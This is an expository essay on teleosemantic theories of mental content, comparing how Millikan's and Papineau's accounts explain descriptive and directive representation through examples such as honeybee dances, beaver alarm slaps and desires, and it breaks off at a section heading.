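# Teleosemantic accounts of descriptive and directive representation

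## What does it mean to explain representation by function?

Beliefs, desires, sentences, maps and animal alarm calls are representations, which means that each is about something else. A representation's content is what it is about and what it represents about that thing. Teleosemantics is a family of philosophical theories that explain content by function, in the sense in which a heart's function is to pump blood. It dates from 1984, when the American philosopher Ruth Millikan published *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. In the same year, the British philosopher David Papineau argued in *Representation and Explanation* that what mental states represent depends on their biological purposes as well as on the structure of the mind.

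Some representations concern how things are and others concern what is to be done. In an example from Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), someone believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet and wants to stay dry. The belief is a descriptive representation. It is supposed to match how things are, and it is true if the umbrella is in the closet (its truth condition) and false otherwise. The desire is a directive representation. It is supposed to bring about the condition it represents, and it is satisfied if the person stays dry (its satisfaction condition) and unsatisfied otherwise. (Many authors say "indicative" and "imperative" instead.) If the closet is empty, the belief is mistaken, but if the person gets wet, the desire is only unsatisfied. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it in 1957 with a grocery list. If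 the list is an inventory and differs from what is in the bag, the error is in the list, but if it is a shopping list, the error is in what was put in the bag.

A theory of content has to explain both descriptive and directive representation. An account of how the word "eggs" on the list comes to stand for eggs does not settle whether the list records eggs or instructs someone to get them. A mind could not work with descriptions alone, either. Millikan (2021) points out in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior* that human beliefs produce no action without suitable desires, and that desires produce none without beliefs about how to fulfil them. Philosophers have nonetheless focused mostly on description, as Butlin (2021) remarks in *Directive Content* and Ward (2026) in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, even though, as Ward notes, neuroscientists and psychologists regularly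 ascribe content to things such as motor commands and error signals. Papineau's (2016) survey of the field, *Teleosemantics*, for example, starts from the idea that all representations have truth conditions and then covers only those, such as beliefs and perceptions, that present something as actually so.

An English sentence plausibly means what it does because speakers understand it in a certain way. But understanding a sentence is itself a mental state with content, and if that state has its content only because a further state interprets it, the explanation never ends. Papineau uses this regress to show that some states must have content in their own right. Teleosemanticists want to explain how these states get their content without relying on facts that already involve meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question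 of what makes a state a representation from the question of what gives it its particular content. The difference between belief and desire raises a third question, which is what makes the content descriptive or directive.

### Functions and malfunctions

A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Nearly all teleosemanticists accept that this is because ancestral hearts helped keep their owners alive by circulating blood, which is why there are hearts today, whereas the noise contributed nothing. On this account, a function is a selected effect, meaning the effect that explains why selection favoured things of a given type. Karen Neander gave an influential version for physiology in 1991. She held that an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, to the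 spread of their genes) and so caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the organ.

Millikan's notion of "proper function" is wider. Roughly, as Millikan (1989) puts it in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect and it exists partly because they had that effect. A separate clause covers new things made by devices that have functions themselves. Copying need not go through genes, so words, customs and tools can have proper functions too.

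A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, and this is what matters for a theory of content. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener still has the function of opening cans even if it is too badly made ever to open one. In the 1970s, the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a rival account, on which a part's function is whatever it does that contributes to some capacity of a larger system. For example, clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle. But as Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) explain in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Millikan, a thing has a function in Cummins's sense only if it actually performs it. A heart that has stopped pumping has therefore lost the function rather than failed to perform it.

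Millikan argues that even typical members of a functional kind may fail to perform their function. Perhaps most mating displays attract no mate. They are still mating displays because earlier displays of that type sometimes attracted mates, which led to more displays of that type. This is her reply to the suggestion that we can make sense of a defective heart by grouping it with typical hearts, which do pump.

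When teleosemanticists write that a heart is "supposed to" pump, they are reporting a fact about its history. Nobody designed the heart, and the phrase doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls these norms descriptive rather than prescriptive. Because function on this account depends entirely on history, Millikan accepts that if molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living person, the organ in its chest would have no function, even though it would pump blood as well as any heart.

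### Normal conditions

Something can have a function even if it usually fails to perform it. The eyeblink reflex is triggered whenever something comes too close to the eye, and Millikan observes that it may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps foreign matter out. Occasional success was enough for selection to preserve the reflex, because blinking takes little effort and an eye injury does serious harm. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilisation is still their function because the few that succeeded are the reason sperm exist today.

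Millikan uses the term "Normal condition", capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word, for a circumstance that we have to mention to explain past successes. These are the occasions when things of a type performed their function. For the eyeblink, one such circumstance is that something is about to get into the eye. For sperm, it is the presence of an ovum, which Artiga uses in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* to show that Normal conditions can be extremely rare. Explanations of how a function was performed vary in detail, and the one that matters for content is the least detailed. For the heart, that explanation includes a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A complete explanation would also include gravity.

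Millikan considers what "normal conditions" means for a mouse called Amos, and settles on the circumstances in which the dispositions of mice have historically helped them to survive. Normal conditions can't be the average across the universe, which is close to empty space near absolute zero. They can't be the average circumstances of mice either, because throwing every other mouse into outer space would then change what is normal for Amos, and his main disposition under normal conditions would be to explode. If they were the circumstances in which a mouse is best equipped to survive, they would include a world without cats. Defining them as the conditions in which the mouse's mechanisms work properly would be circular, because working properly is what the definition was meant to help explain.

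The notion of Normal conditions lets us distinguish two ways of failing. A thing may be damaged, like the diseased heart, or it may be sound but in the wrong circumstances, like a healthy sperm with no ovum nearby. According to Millikan (2021), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, cognitive mechanisms are especially prone to the second kind of failure because much of what they do depends on the world outside the body, which an organism has far more trouble keeping stable than its own insides. When someone forms a false belief or a healthy desire goes unfulfilled, often "it is, as it were, the world that fails us."

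### Producers, consumers and error

Hearts and eyelids have functions but don't represent anything. To explain representation, Millikan adds two cooperating mechanisms, a producer that makes the representation and a consumer that uses it. Selection has shaped each to work with the other. The two may belong to different animals. When a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers that hear the slap dive for cover. The slapping beaver is the producer and the listening beavers are the consumers. Producer and consumer may also be parts of one animal, as in a frog whose visual system produces a signal and whose motor system responds by darting out the tongue.

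To work out what the beaver's slap represents, taken purely as a description, we first identify the function of the consumers' response, which is to get beavers out of danger. We then ask what had to be the case on the past occasions when diving achieved this. There had to be danger nearby, because otherwise the beavers that dived only wasted time and energy. Danger at the time and place of the slap is therefore a Normal condition for the success of the response, and on Millikan's theory it is the slap's truth condition. Diving beavers also need oxygen, but as Ryder and colleagues point out, the time and place of slaps vary with the time and place of danger and have nothing to do with where the oxygen is, so the slap does not represent oxygen.

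Suppose a beaver slaps its tail at a drifting log. The slap still represents danger, because the history that gives it this content has not changed. There is no danger, so the slap is false. Simpler theories have trouble accounting for such errors. One proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox in bad light and, as we would ordinarily say, mistakes it for a cat. If small foxes sometimes cause her state, then on this proposal its content must be something like "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to any other apparent error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as the basic difficulty for crude causal theories. An appeal to function avoids it, because what a state is supposed to correspond to can differ from what causes it on a given day.

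A representation can even be wrong most of the time. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau describes a hypothetical case in which the monkeys give the eagle call so readily that clouds and aeroplanes prompt the great majority of calls. This would make biological sense, because looking up needlessly does little harm, while missing an eagle may be fatal. Most calls would then be false, but they would still mean "eagle", because looking up helped the monkeys only when an eagle was there.

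Directive representations fail by going unsatisfied rather than by misrepresenting. Ryder and colleagues give the example of a state in the motor cortex (the part of the brain that controls movement) whose function is to get the rest of the motor system to put the limbs in a certain position. That position is its satisfaction condition. If someone is holding the arm down, the state goes unsatisfied, but it has the same content as it would have had if the arm had been free. The consumer of the motor state is supposed to produce the represented condition, whereas the consumer's response to the beaver's slap succeeds only if the represented condition already obtains. Millikan distinguishes descriptive from directive representation in roughly this way. Her account also allows directives to fail very often, and she grants that the overwhelming majority of our desires may never be satisfied.

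### Learned functions, and where to look for content

Most teleosemanticists hold that functions can come from learning as well as from the evolution of species. Otherwise the theory would cover little of human thought, since natural selection has not favoured any beliefs about umbrellas, for example. Millikan imagines rewarding a person with a smile for each blink until blinking becomes a habit. The learning mechanism established the blinks because they produced smiles, so producing smiles is now their function, whether or not the person knows it. Papineau had already appealed to learning in 1984, and Fred Dretske, another early teleosemanticist, appealed to conditioning in 1986. More recently, the philosopher Justin Garson has argued for a looser notion of selection, which requires only that the brain keep some structures and lose others, not that it copy them. How far to loosen the notion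 is still unsettled, and the answer determines, among other things, whether training an artificial neural network can count as selection.

Teleosemanticists also disagree about which mechanism's function fixes content, and the frog is their standard example. For Millikan and Papineau, the consumer matters most, though Millikan rejects the common reading on which the producer contributes nothing to content. Ancestral frogs got nourishment from darting out their tongues only when food was in front of them, so on Millikan's theory the signal from the frog's visual system represents frog food. Dretske and Neander focus on the producer instead. For Dretske, a representation's content is what it has the function of indicating. For Neander, it is what the sensory system was selected to respond to, and since a frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, the signal represents something small, dark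 and moving. If a frog snaps at a small, dark, inedible pellet moving past it, the frog has misrepresented the pellet on Millikan's theory but represented it correctly on Neander's.

Neander devised her theory for perception, where the thing represented comes first and causes the state that represents it. A directive's satisfaction condition is met afterwards, if at all.

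## How do a representation's users make it descriptive or directive?

Ruth Millikan explains the content of both desires and descriptions by the mechanisms that use them. A desire's content can't be whatever caused it, because someone can want to stay dry before anything has happened that would satisfy the desire. Millikan set out her theory in chapter 6 of *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, restated it in "Biosemantics" (1989), and in 1995 used it to explain how beliefs differ from desires.

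### Intentional icons

Millikan's basic notion is the intentional icon. "Intentional" here means "about something", not "on purpose". "Icon" comes from C. S. Peirce, who used it for signs that work by being structured like the things they are about. An intentional icon stands between a cooperating producer and consumer, and the proper working of each is a Normal condition for the other to perform its function.

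An icon also has to map onto the world by a rule that pairs each form the icon could take with a possible state of affairs, so that changes in the icon correspond to changes in the state of affairs. The beaver's slap is a limiting case, since it varies only in when and where it occurs. In *Some Different Ways to Think* (2008), Millikan calls icons that vary this little "signals".

There are two kinds of icon, and they differ in how the state of affairs that the rule pairs with the icon is related to the consumer's work:

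1. An icon is indicative if the Normal explanation of how its consumer succeeds mentions that this state of affairs obtains. The state of affairs is then the icon's truth condition.
2. An icon is imperative if it has the function of guiding its consumer to produce this state of affairs. The state of affairs is then the icon's satisfaction condition.

Indicative icons are descriptive representations and imperative icons are directive ones. The motor cortex state that is supposed to move the limbs into a certain position is an imperative icon, because different states of the cortex are supposed to produce correspondingly different positions. Ryder and colleagues point out that such a state can therefore represent a position that no ancestor's limbs were ever in.

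### Why only directives are defined by what they do

The two definitions are asymmetric. An imperative icon has the function of producing a particular effect, and that effect is its content. An indicative icon must also help its consumer, but it is indicative because of the conditions under which it does so, rather than any particular effect. In a passage that Ryder and colleagues quote, Millikan writes that what makes an icon indicative "has nothing to do with what it does".

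The belief that the umbrella is in the closet may send its owner there on a wet day, or lead the owner to conclude that Susan, who had borrowed the umbrella, has returned it. These effects have little in common, and the belief may later have others. But Millikan observes that in each case the umbrella has to be in the closet for the belief to help in the way that beliefs are designed to help. The desire to stay dry, by contrast, may lead someone to fetch an umbrella or wait in a doorway, depending on the circumstances, but all these actions are supposed to have the same result, which is that the person stays dry.

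Declarative sentences look like an exception, because Millikan holds that they do have a characteristic function. In *The Language – Thought Partnership* (2014) it is, roughly, to produce or activate true beliefs in the hearer, just as the function of imperative sentences is to get the hearer to comply. But this function depends on the sentence's truth condition, which the sentence does nothing to bring about. Hearers go on turning declarative sentences into beliefs only because enough of those sentences are true, and Millikan remarks that nobody could learn a language in which too many were false.

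If use fixes content, how a belief arose shouldn't affect whether it is true. Suppose someone concludes from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. The belief is true and will serve its owner as well as if the evidence had been good. Millikan uses this example, which Ryder and colleagues report, against theories on which a representation has the function of carrying information. A function is always an effect, but whether a state carries information depends on its origin.

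The producer also matters, though Millikan says she left its role in the background in "Biosemantics" because she mainly wanted to distinguish her view from causal and informational theories. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan (2021) requires that producers have had, at least under some past conditions, a systematic way of making representations vary with what they represent. She uses this requirement to answer an objection from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. Only those consequences of a belief that reach the believer can affect how the believer fares, so Peacocke asks why the belief's truth condition isn't merely that those consequences hold. Millikan answers that no mechanism could vary the beliefs it produces according to which of their consequences will one day make a difference to the thinker. Beliefs about all things of some kind, such as all stars, raise the same worry, since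 some stars are too far away ever to affect anyone. She replies that most such beliefs concern small domains in which every member can matter, like the belief that all the cookies are gone. These everyday cases establish the mapping rule, which then applies to beliefs about all stars as well.

Some beliefs have no use when someone acquires them. Millikan (2025), in *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, suggests that humans may have been the first animals to collect such facts. Other animals may use perception only to guide action, as we use the sight of a staircase to place our feet. She draws on the work of Herbert Terrace, who tried for three years to teach a chimpanzee sign language and concluded that apes produce signs only as imperatives. On her theory, even a belief that nobody ever uses can be true or false, because its truth condition depends on past uses of beliefs that the same mechanisms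 produced.

### The honeybee's dance

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, waggling along a straight line. The angle between this line and the vertical corresponds to the angle between the direction of the nectar and the direction of the sun, and the length of the waggle corresponds to the distance. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that each second of waggling corresponds to 1,000 metres. Then if the sun is at a compass bearing of *s* degrees, a dance that is *a* degrees clockwise from the vertical and lasts *t* seconds maps onto the place whose position relative to the hive is

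bearing = *s* + *a*, distance = 1,000 × *t* metres.

When the sun is at 150 degrees, a dance at 40 degrees that lasts 0.8 seconds maps onto a place, L, 800 metres from the hive at a bearing of 190 degrees.

To find the truth condition, we start with the consumers, the mechanisms in the watching bees that turn the dance into a flight. One of their functions is to get the bees to nectar. When ancestral bees found nectar by reacting to a dance, in the great majority of cases they did so because there was nectar at the place that the rule pairs with the dance. Nectar at that place is therefore a Normal condition for the consumers' success, and this dance is true if there is nectar at L.

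For the satisfaction condition, we ask what the dance is supposed to make the consumers do. Bees still react to dances in this way because dances got their ancestors to fly to the places that the rule pairs with them. This dance is therefore satisfied if the watching bees fly to L. (On Millikan's view it is descriptive and directive at once.)

If the dancer turns 10 degrees further from the vertical, the bearing becomes 200 degrees, and both conditions concern a place about 140 metres from L. If the dancer keeps the original angle but waggles for 1.2 seconds, both conditions concern a place in the same direction as L but 1,200 metres from the hive. Once the sun has moved to a bearing of 165 degrees, a dance at 40 degrees maps onto a place at a bearing of 205 degrees, and a bee that has been to L must dance at 25 degrees instead.

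Suppose there is no nectar at L, but the watching bees come across nectar on their way there, 500 metres out on the same line. The dance has led them to nectar, but it is still false. Millikan gives several cases like this, including one in which a strong wind blows the bees off course and onto nectar, and she adds that it would make no difference if a few ancestral bees had been lucky in the same way. The one explanation that covers most past successes fixes the truth condition. A dance can also be true but unsatisfied, as when there is nectar at L but a predator catches the bees on the way.

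The bees also need mild weather, clean air and a sun that is not in eclipse, but the dance doesn't represent these, for the same reason that the beaver's slap doesn't represent oxygen. We have to mention the sun and the hive to state the dance's truth condition in English, but the dance doesn't represent them either. Millikan points out that no change to the dance would make it give the position of nectar relative to anything else. Bees also have no dance for telling each other where there is no nectar.

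Millikan's theory can give content to entirely new representations because the rule covers them too. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees, the rule pairs that dance with a place. But Shea (2013) points out in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* that any two collections of the same size can be paired one-to-one in many ways, and some of those pairings match this dance with a place due north of the hive. He concludes that requiring a mapping does nothing by itself to fix content. The functions of the producer and consumer alone fix it, by determining which pairing matters. He intends this to defend Millikan against the objection that mappings are too easy to find.

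An odd rule could also agree with the whole history of bee dances, such as the ordinary rule except that a dance at 84 degrees maps onto a place due north. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, answers a problem of this form by arguing that the exception does not help explain why ancestors succeeded. Similarly, a red, fur-lined coat keeps its wearer warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is red. She admits to assuming that some properties are natural and others are artificial assemblages, so that the odd rule really is the ordinary rule with something added. Someone who rejects that assumption will not accept the reply, but will also have trouble with explanations of any kind.

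### No content without mood or attitude

Philosophers often divide a mental state into a content and an attitude. On this view, believing that the door is shut and wanting it to be shut have the same content but different attitudes. This suggests that we could explain how a state comes to be about the door's being shut before explaining why it is a belief.

Millikan's theory rules out that order of explanation. To find out what a state represents, we have to ask either what must be the case for its consumer to succeed or what its consumer is supposed to produce, and the answers can be different. When a hen finds food it calls its chicks. If we ask the first question about the call, the answer is that there is food here now. If we ask the second, it is that the chicks are to come and eat. There is no third, neutral content that the call has before we ask either question. Millikan puts the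 general point by writing that "there is no such thing as content without mood or attitude". ("Mood" is the grammatical counterpart of attitude, as in the imperative mood.)

Still, the belief that the door is shut and the desire that it be shut have something in common. Millikan can accept this, because she thinks we abstract content from a fuller description of a state's role. The belief and the desire map onto the same state of affairs, which is a Normal condition for the belief and an intended effect of the desire. This doesn't explain why the concept of a door makes the same contribution to both. The example of a bee dance doesn't help explain it, because the dance has no parts that could appear in another kind of representation. Millikan concedes that we don't yet know much about the general principles by which human concepts develop.

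### Which effect does a directive represent?

When a hen calls, her chicks run to her, peck, swallow the food, grow, and eventually have chicks of their own. Selection favoured the call because of this whole series of effects, so an account of directive content must explain why the call means "come here and eat" rather than "have offspring" or "contract your leg muscles". Artiga's principle for directive content is that if a representation is supposed to make its consumer produce an effect, it directively represents that effect. Without some restriction, this principle would include the entire series in the call's content.

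The mapping rule can exclude the later effects. Where and when the chicks eat varies with where and when the hen calls, but nothing in the call corresponds to differences in how many offspring they will have. Likewise, a change in the angle of a bee dance changes where the bees go, while colony growth is a benefit of every successful dance. Millikan uses the same test to exclude the weather from the dance's truth condition, and it seems to work equally well for effects.

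Variation with the dance doesn't exclude earlier effects, such as the bees' wing movements, which vary with it just as their destination does. Millikan doesn't pick a single effect. She discusses male hoverflies, which hover in one spot and dart off to intercept passing females. A male turns through an angle that depends on where the target's image falls on his retina and how fast the image is moving. For example, when the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, he turns 130 degrees to the right. Millikan calls this the proximal rule, and contrasts it with a distal rule, which is to catch any female that comes into view. The hoverfly has the biological purpose of following both rules, and he follows the distal rule by following the proximal one.

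An animal can carry out the means correctly without achieving the end. Male hoverflies chase pebbles and distant birds as well as females, and a male that turns perfectly towards a pebble has followed the proximal rule but will not find a mate there. Millikan also discusses rats, which avoid the taste of any food they ate shortly before falling ill. If an infection caused the illness, a rat that avoids the food is doing what its learning mechanism is supposed to make it do, but this does not protect it from poison, and it could even starve as a result.

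Millikan describes directive signals in the same layered way. A rat pup a few days old begins to suck only when it is hungry. On Millikan's account, the hunger signal directs the pup to suck and, by sucking, to end its shortage of food. The directive content of a simple signal is then a short series of effects rather than a single one. So if the bees reach L and find no nectar, there is no definite answer to whether the dance was satisfied, because they went where they were supposed to but didn't get the nectar. A more definite answer would seem to add little to our understanding of bees.

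A person's desire needs a more definite satisfaction condition, and Millikan's account can provide one. The desire to stay dry can lead to quite different movements on different days, so none of these movements is the effect that the desire regularly has the function of producing. Many desires serve good health, so that benefit doesn't distinguish this desire from the desire for a warm meal. That leaves staying dry as the satisfaction condition. However, this solution requires several routes to the same end, so it isn't available for the bee or the hoverfly.

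### Desires that are never satisfied

Many desires fail, but that alone doesn't show that desires lack the function of getting themselves satisfied. Sperm have the function of fertilizing an egg, even though most never do.

Some desires, however, have no past successes. Millikan mentions the desire to square the circle, which means using only a ruler and compasses to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Mathematicians have proved this impossible, so nobody has ever fulfilled the desire. A comparison with sperm doesn't help, because every sperm has ancestors that reached an egg.

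Millikan replies that the relevant history belongs to the systems that make and use desires. Their job is to produce desires whose fulfilment would benefit the person, and to be moved by those desires to fulfil them. They survived because they did this often enough, with desires of many kinds. A new desire gets its function, which Millikan calls a derived function, from the system that produced it. Similarly, a dance at 84 degrees directs bees to a place even if no bee has danced at that angle before. The system may also produce representations that nobody can act on. Millikan notes that bees ignore a dance if it maps onto a place where they have previously found a large body of water. The dance still has the same directive content as it would if there were a meadow there.

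This reply depends on a general description of what the system does, which a critic may think too general. Another of Millikan's examples is the desire that it rain tomorrow. Human desires have their effects mainly by moving human bodies, and moving one's body has never been a normal way of producing rain. So perhaps the system's function was only to fulfil desires that its owner could do something about. If so, the desire for rain is not supposed to bring about rain, and on Millikan's definition it isn't a directive representation.

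But the critic has confused a condition for performing a function with a limit on the function itself. A heart needs oxygen to pump blood, but pumping blood is still its function when it has no oxygen. Being able to do something about one's desire is the same kind of condition. Millikan writes that the system is supposed to fulfil desires "given certain additional propitious inner and outer circumstances", and for someone who wants rain those circumstances are missing.

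## How does Papineau tie the content of beliefs to the content of desires?

David Papineau explains the content of desires first and then uses it to explain the content of beliefs, whereas Millikan defines descriptive and directive representation independently of each other. Papineau developed this theory in "Representation and Explanation" (1984), *Reality and Representation* (1987) and "The Teleological Theory of Representation", chapter 3 of his *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993).

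Papineau started from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role between perception and behaviour. He argued in 1984 that this leaves out what beliefs and desires represent. Two internal states may together make someone walk to the fridge, and we can cite them as causes of the walking without mentioning that either is about ice cream. Adding more distant effects to the causal role raises the same difficulty as Joan's belief about the fox, since a desire for ice cream may also lead to a stomach ache without being a desire for "ice cream or a stomach ache". Something has to determine which of a desire's results the desire is for.

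### From desires to beliefs

Papineau uses function to single out this result, and the rest of the theory follows from that:

1. A desire's satisfaction condition is the effect it has the function of producing. This is the effect that led natural selection or learning to favour the ability to form desires of that type.
2. A belief has no particular effect of its own. Its function is to help bring about whatever would satisfy the desires it is working with.
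3. A belief's truth condition is therefore the condition under which actions based on it will satisfy those desires.

In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau gives the example of someone, say Anna, who wants ice cream and goes to the fridge because of a belief, B. Suppose Anna still forms desires of this type because earlier ones led her to eat ice cream. Her desire is then satisfied if she eats ice cream. To interpret B, we ask when going to the fridge will get her some, which is when there is ice cream in the fridge. With other desires, B would lead to other actions. If she wanted to save the ice cream during a power cut, for example, B might make her take a cool box to the fridge, but this too would work only if there was ice cream there. So B is true if there is ice cream in the fridge, regardless of what caused B. Anna may be so forgetful that her beliefs about the fridge usually come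 from what was in it last week, but they are still beliefs about what is in it now.

Papineau thinks we need truth conditions to explain why people get what they want, rather than why they move as they do. In another of his examples, a man believes that there are lobsters in a bay and puts his traps there. He would do so whether or not the belief was true, but if it is true, he also catches lobsters. In *Naturalistic Representation*, a review of Papineau's 1987 book, Devitt (1991) finds another reason for ascribing truth much more promising than this one, namely that we learn about the world from what other people believe. He admits that nobody has found it easy to work out the details.

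### One equation with two unknowns

The third step is older than teleosemantics. In 1927 the British philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that we might call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in 1990 under the name "success semantics". This view holds that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief will fulfil the desires that motivate them.

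Papineau accepts this but points out that it explains truth by assuming satisfaction, which needs explaining just as much. It would not help to add that a desire's satisfaction condition is whatever is guaranteed to result from acting on it when the beliefs involved are true, because both claims state the same principle, that actions based on true beliefs satisfy desires. Papineau compares relying on this principle alone to solving one equation with two unknowns. Suppose we decide that Anna wants mustard, not ice cream, and believes that there is mustard in the fridge. If we change the rest of her beliefs and desires to match, true beliefs will still lead to satisfied desires, so the principle gives us no reason to choose the ice cream interpretation over the mustard one.

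The desire's function gives us a reason to say that Anna wants ice cream rather than mustard, because her earlier desires survived by getting her ice cream. Papineau therefore argued in *Explanation in Psychology* (1990) that success semantics and the teleological theory need each other.

Papineau defines a desire's function only by the results that led to the desire being favoured, and we could discover those results without first knowing what anyone believed. Because the definition doesn't mention true beliefs, it isn't circular. A critic may reply that the theory is still circular, since a desire produces nothing without the help of beliefs. Papineau agrees that the two depend on each other in this way, but so do the heart and the lungs, and we can still state their functions separately.

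Success semanticists have tried to define satisfaction without appealing to biological function. Bertrand Russell suggested in 1921 that whatever makes a desire go away satisfies it. Papineau objects that eating salted peanuts often strengthens the desire for them, and that people sometimes stop wanting things because they can't have them. Fred Dretske proposed instead that a desire is for the result that reinforces the behaviour that led to it, making the person more likely to repeat that behaviour. Papineau replies that he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but he hasn't come to want to visit the shop for its own sake.

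Whyte combined the two ideas in 1991. On his account, a basic desire is for whatever makes it go away in a way that makes the behaviour responsible more likely when the desire is next active. The corner shop is a weak objection to this, because someone who found chocolate there may well go back the next time he wants some, even if he has no other interest in the shop. But Whyte himself pointed out that if someone slips cherries into a woman's handbag unnoticed, her desire to have cherries is satisfied, yet the desire doesn't go away and she learns nothing from it. He therefore restricted the account to normal conditions, which he explained in terms of improved perception. Chandler objects that Whyte still hasn't explained what fulfils non-basic desires. Unnoticed cherries are no problem for Papineau, since a desire can produce the effect it has the function of producing without anyone noticing.

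Success semantics, unlike Papineau's theory, also does not require a history of selection. If an exact double of Anna came together by accident, it could have beliefs and desires on Whyte's account but would have none on Papineau's. In 1993 Papineau answered that a scientific account of representation may overturn some everyday judgements, including the judgement that such a double would have beliefs and desires. In his 2016 survey he instead defends the theory as a discovery about what actual representations have in common, like the discovery that water is H2O, and grants that it would be false if an accidental double really existed. He thinks there are no such doubles, because mechanisms this complex don't arise by chance. He is probably right, but by defending the theory this way he concedes to Whyte that selection is not part of what we ordinarily mean by representation.

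### Does true belief guarantee success?

A single true belief doesn't guarantee that an action will succeed. Anna may be right about the ice cream but wrong about where the fridge is. Papineau can't add "provided that her other beliefs are true", because that would use truth to define truth. Hugh Mellor, another success semanticist, had suggested looking at actions that depend on only one belief. But as Papineau points out, the only beliefs that can produce an action on their own are beliefs about means, such as Anna's belief that going to the fridge will get her ice cream.

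He proposes instead to fix the truth conditions of all a person's beliefs together, as we solve simultaneous equations. Suppose Anna fetches ice cream because of B and another belief, K. On a different day she fetches milk because of K and a third belief, M. Both actions succeed only if the fridge is in the kitchen, but the first also requires ice cream in the fridge, and the second requires milk in it. K helps cause both actions, so we assign it the condition they share, that the fridge is in the kitchen. By comparing enough actions we could, in principle, find a condition for every belief.

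Reasoning adds a complication. Most beliefs affect action only through inferences about what to do, and someone who reasons badly can fail even if all their initial beliefs are true. The guarantee therefore holds only for valid inferences, and philosophers usually define a valid inference as one that preserves truth. To avoid another circle, Papineau first describes the functions of desires, beliefs and inference without using the words "true" or "valid". Desires have the function of producing certain results, and beliefs have the function of occurring in certain circumstances. Inference has the function of producing new beliefs whose circumstances are sure to obtain if those of the old beliefs do. He then calls a belief true if it occurs in the circumstances it is supposed to, and an inference valid if it performs its function of preserving truth. Whyte can't give this answer without reintroducing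 functions.

However, nobody has beliefs about everything an action depends on. If Anna is to get her ice cream, there must be enough oxygen in the room and gravity must work as usual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this objection, which John Perry made in 1993, and concludes that Papineau's account of belief needs some further change, though it is unclear what. The trouble comes from the word "guarantees", since ice cream in the fridge guarantees very little by itself. Papineau's remarks about selection suggest a weaker reading. He writes that selection favours dispositions to form a certain belief when a certain condition holds. Anna's beliefs about the fridge vary with what is in it and not with the oxygen supply, so Papineau could exclude oxygen on much the same grounds as Millikan does.

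Success doesn't guarantee truth, either. A thirsty monkey may set out for a stream that has dried up and find a pool on the way. Papineau counts its belief as false, for much the same reason that Millikan gives in the case of bees that find nectar by luck.

A few beliefs could never lead to success. If the belief that all one's actions will fail is true, for example, then no action based on it will satisfy any desire. Papineau replies that such a belief is made up of concepts that get their content from other beliefs, which can guide action, and that we can work out what the belief represents from these concepts. How well this works depends on his account of concepts. In 1987 he applied the teleological theory directly only to observational concepts. Any other concept, he held, refers to the thing whose place among causes in the world matches the concept's own place in thought. Devitt objects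 that this fails for most words in the dictionary. The concept of a bachelor depends on its link with the concept of being unmarried, but there is no matching causal link between bachelors and unmarried things. In 1993 Papineau said instead that a concept's content is its regular contribution to the success conditions of the beliefs that contain it. This avoids the objection but leaves most of the details unspecified.

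### Why isn't every desire for reproduction?

Papineau's theory seems to imply that the desire for sex is a desire for children, because natural selection favoured it for leading to children. By the same reasoning, all our innate desires would seem to be for reproduction in the end. But people often want sex without wanting children.

Papineau explains why selection gave our ancestors more immediate goals than reproduction. Working out the best way to reproduce was too hard for them, but they could get warmth, food and sex, which usually led to reproduction anyway. He contrasts us with imaginary beings whose only goal is to pass on their genes, and who would stop eating chocolate on learning that it was fattening and did nothing for reproduction. We carry on eating it, which is good evidence that we have separate desires. It doesn't yet show that we can tell them apart with a theory based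 on function, since the desire for sex also has the function of producing children.

In 1993 Papineau suggested that the function peculiar to a desire is to produce the result we pursue whether or not we believe that anything further will come of it. This gives the right answer about chocolate, but it uses beliefs to fix the content of desires, while the theory is supposed to use desires to fix the content of beliefs. In *Is Representation Rife?* he borrows a different test from Karen Neander, which is to ask what would show that a thing was malfunctioning. If no oxygen reaches the muscles, the heart may be malfunctioning rather than the lungs. But if the blood doesn't take up oxygen, the lungs are malfunctioning, so their peculiar function is to oxygenate the blood. Papineau argues that, in the same way, a lack of children may be due to the reproductive organs, while a lack of sex shows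 that the desire for sex is malfunctioning. The desire's peculiar function is therefore to lead to sex, and sex is its satisfaction condition.

Neander's test excludes later effects well, but it may exclude too much. Someone may go without sex because nobody is willing, or because of false beliefs about who is, without anything being wrong with the desire. By the same test, the desire's peculiar function might be only to prompt some action or other. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that philosophers still disagree about whether Papineau has solved the problem. He could reply that the actions vary with the person's beliefs, and that sex is the earliest result they are all supposed to have. Millikan's theory made staying dry the content of a desire for a similar reason. But this reply would determine the desire's content by the variety of routes to the result rather than by the idea of malfunction.

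### Useful false beliefs

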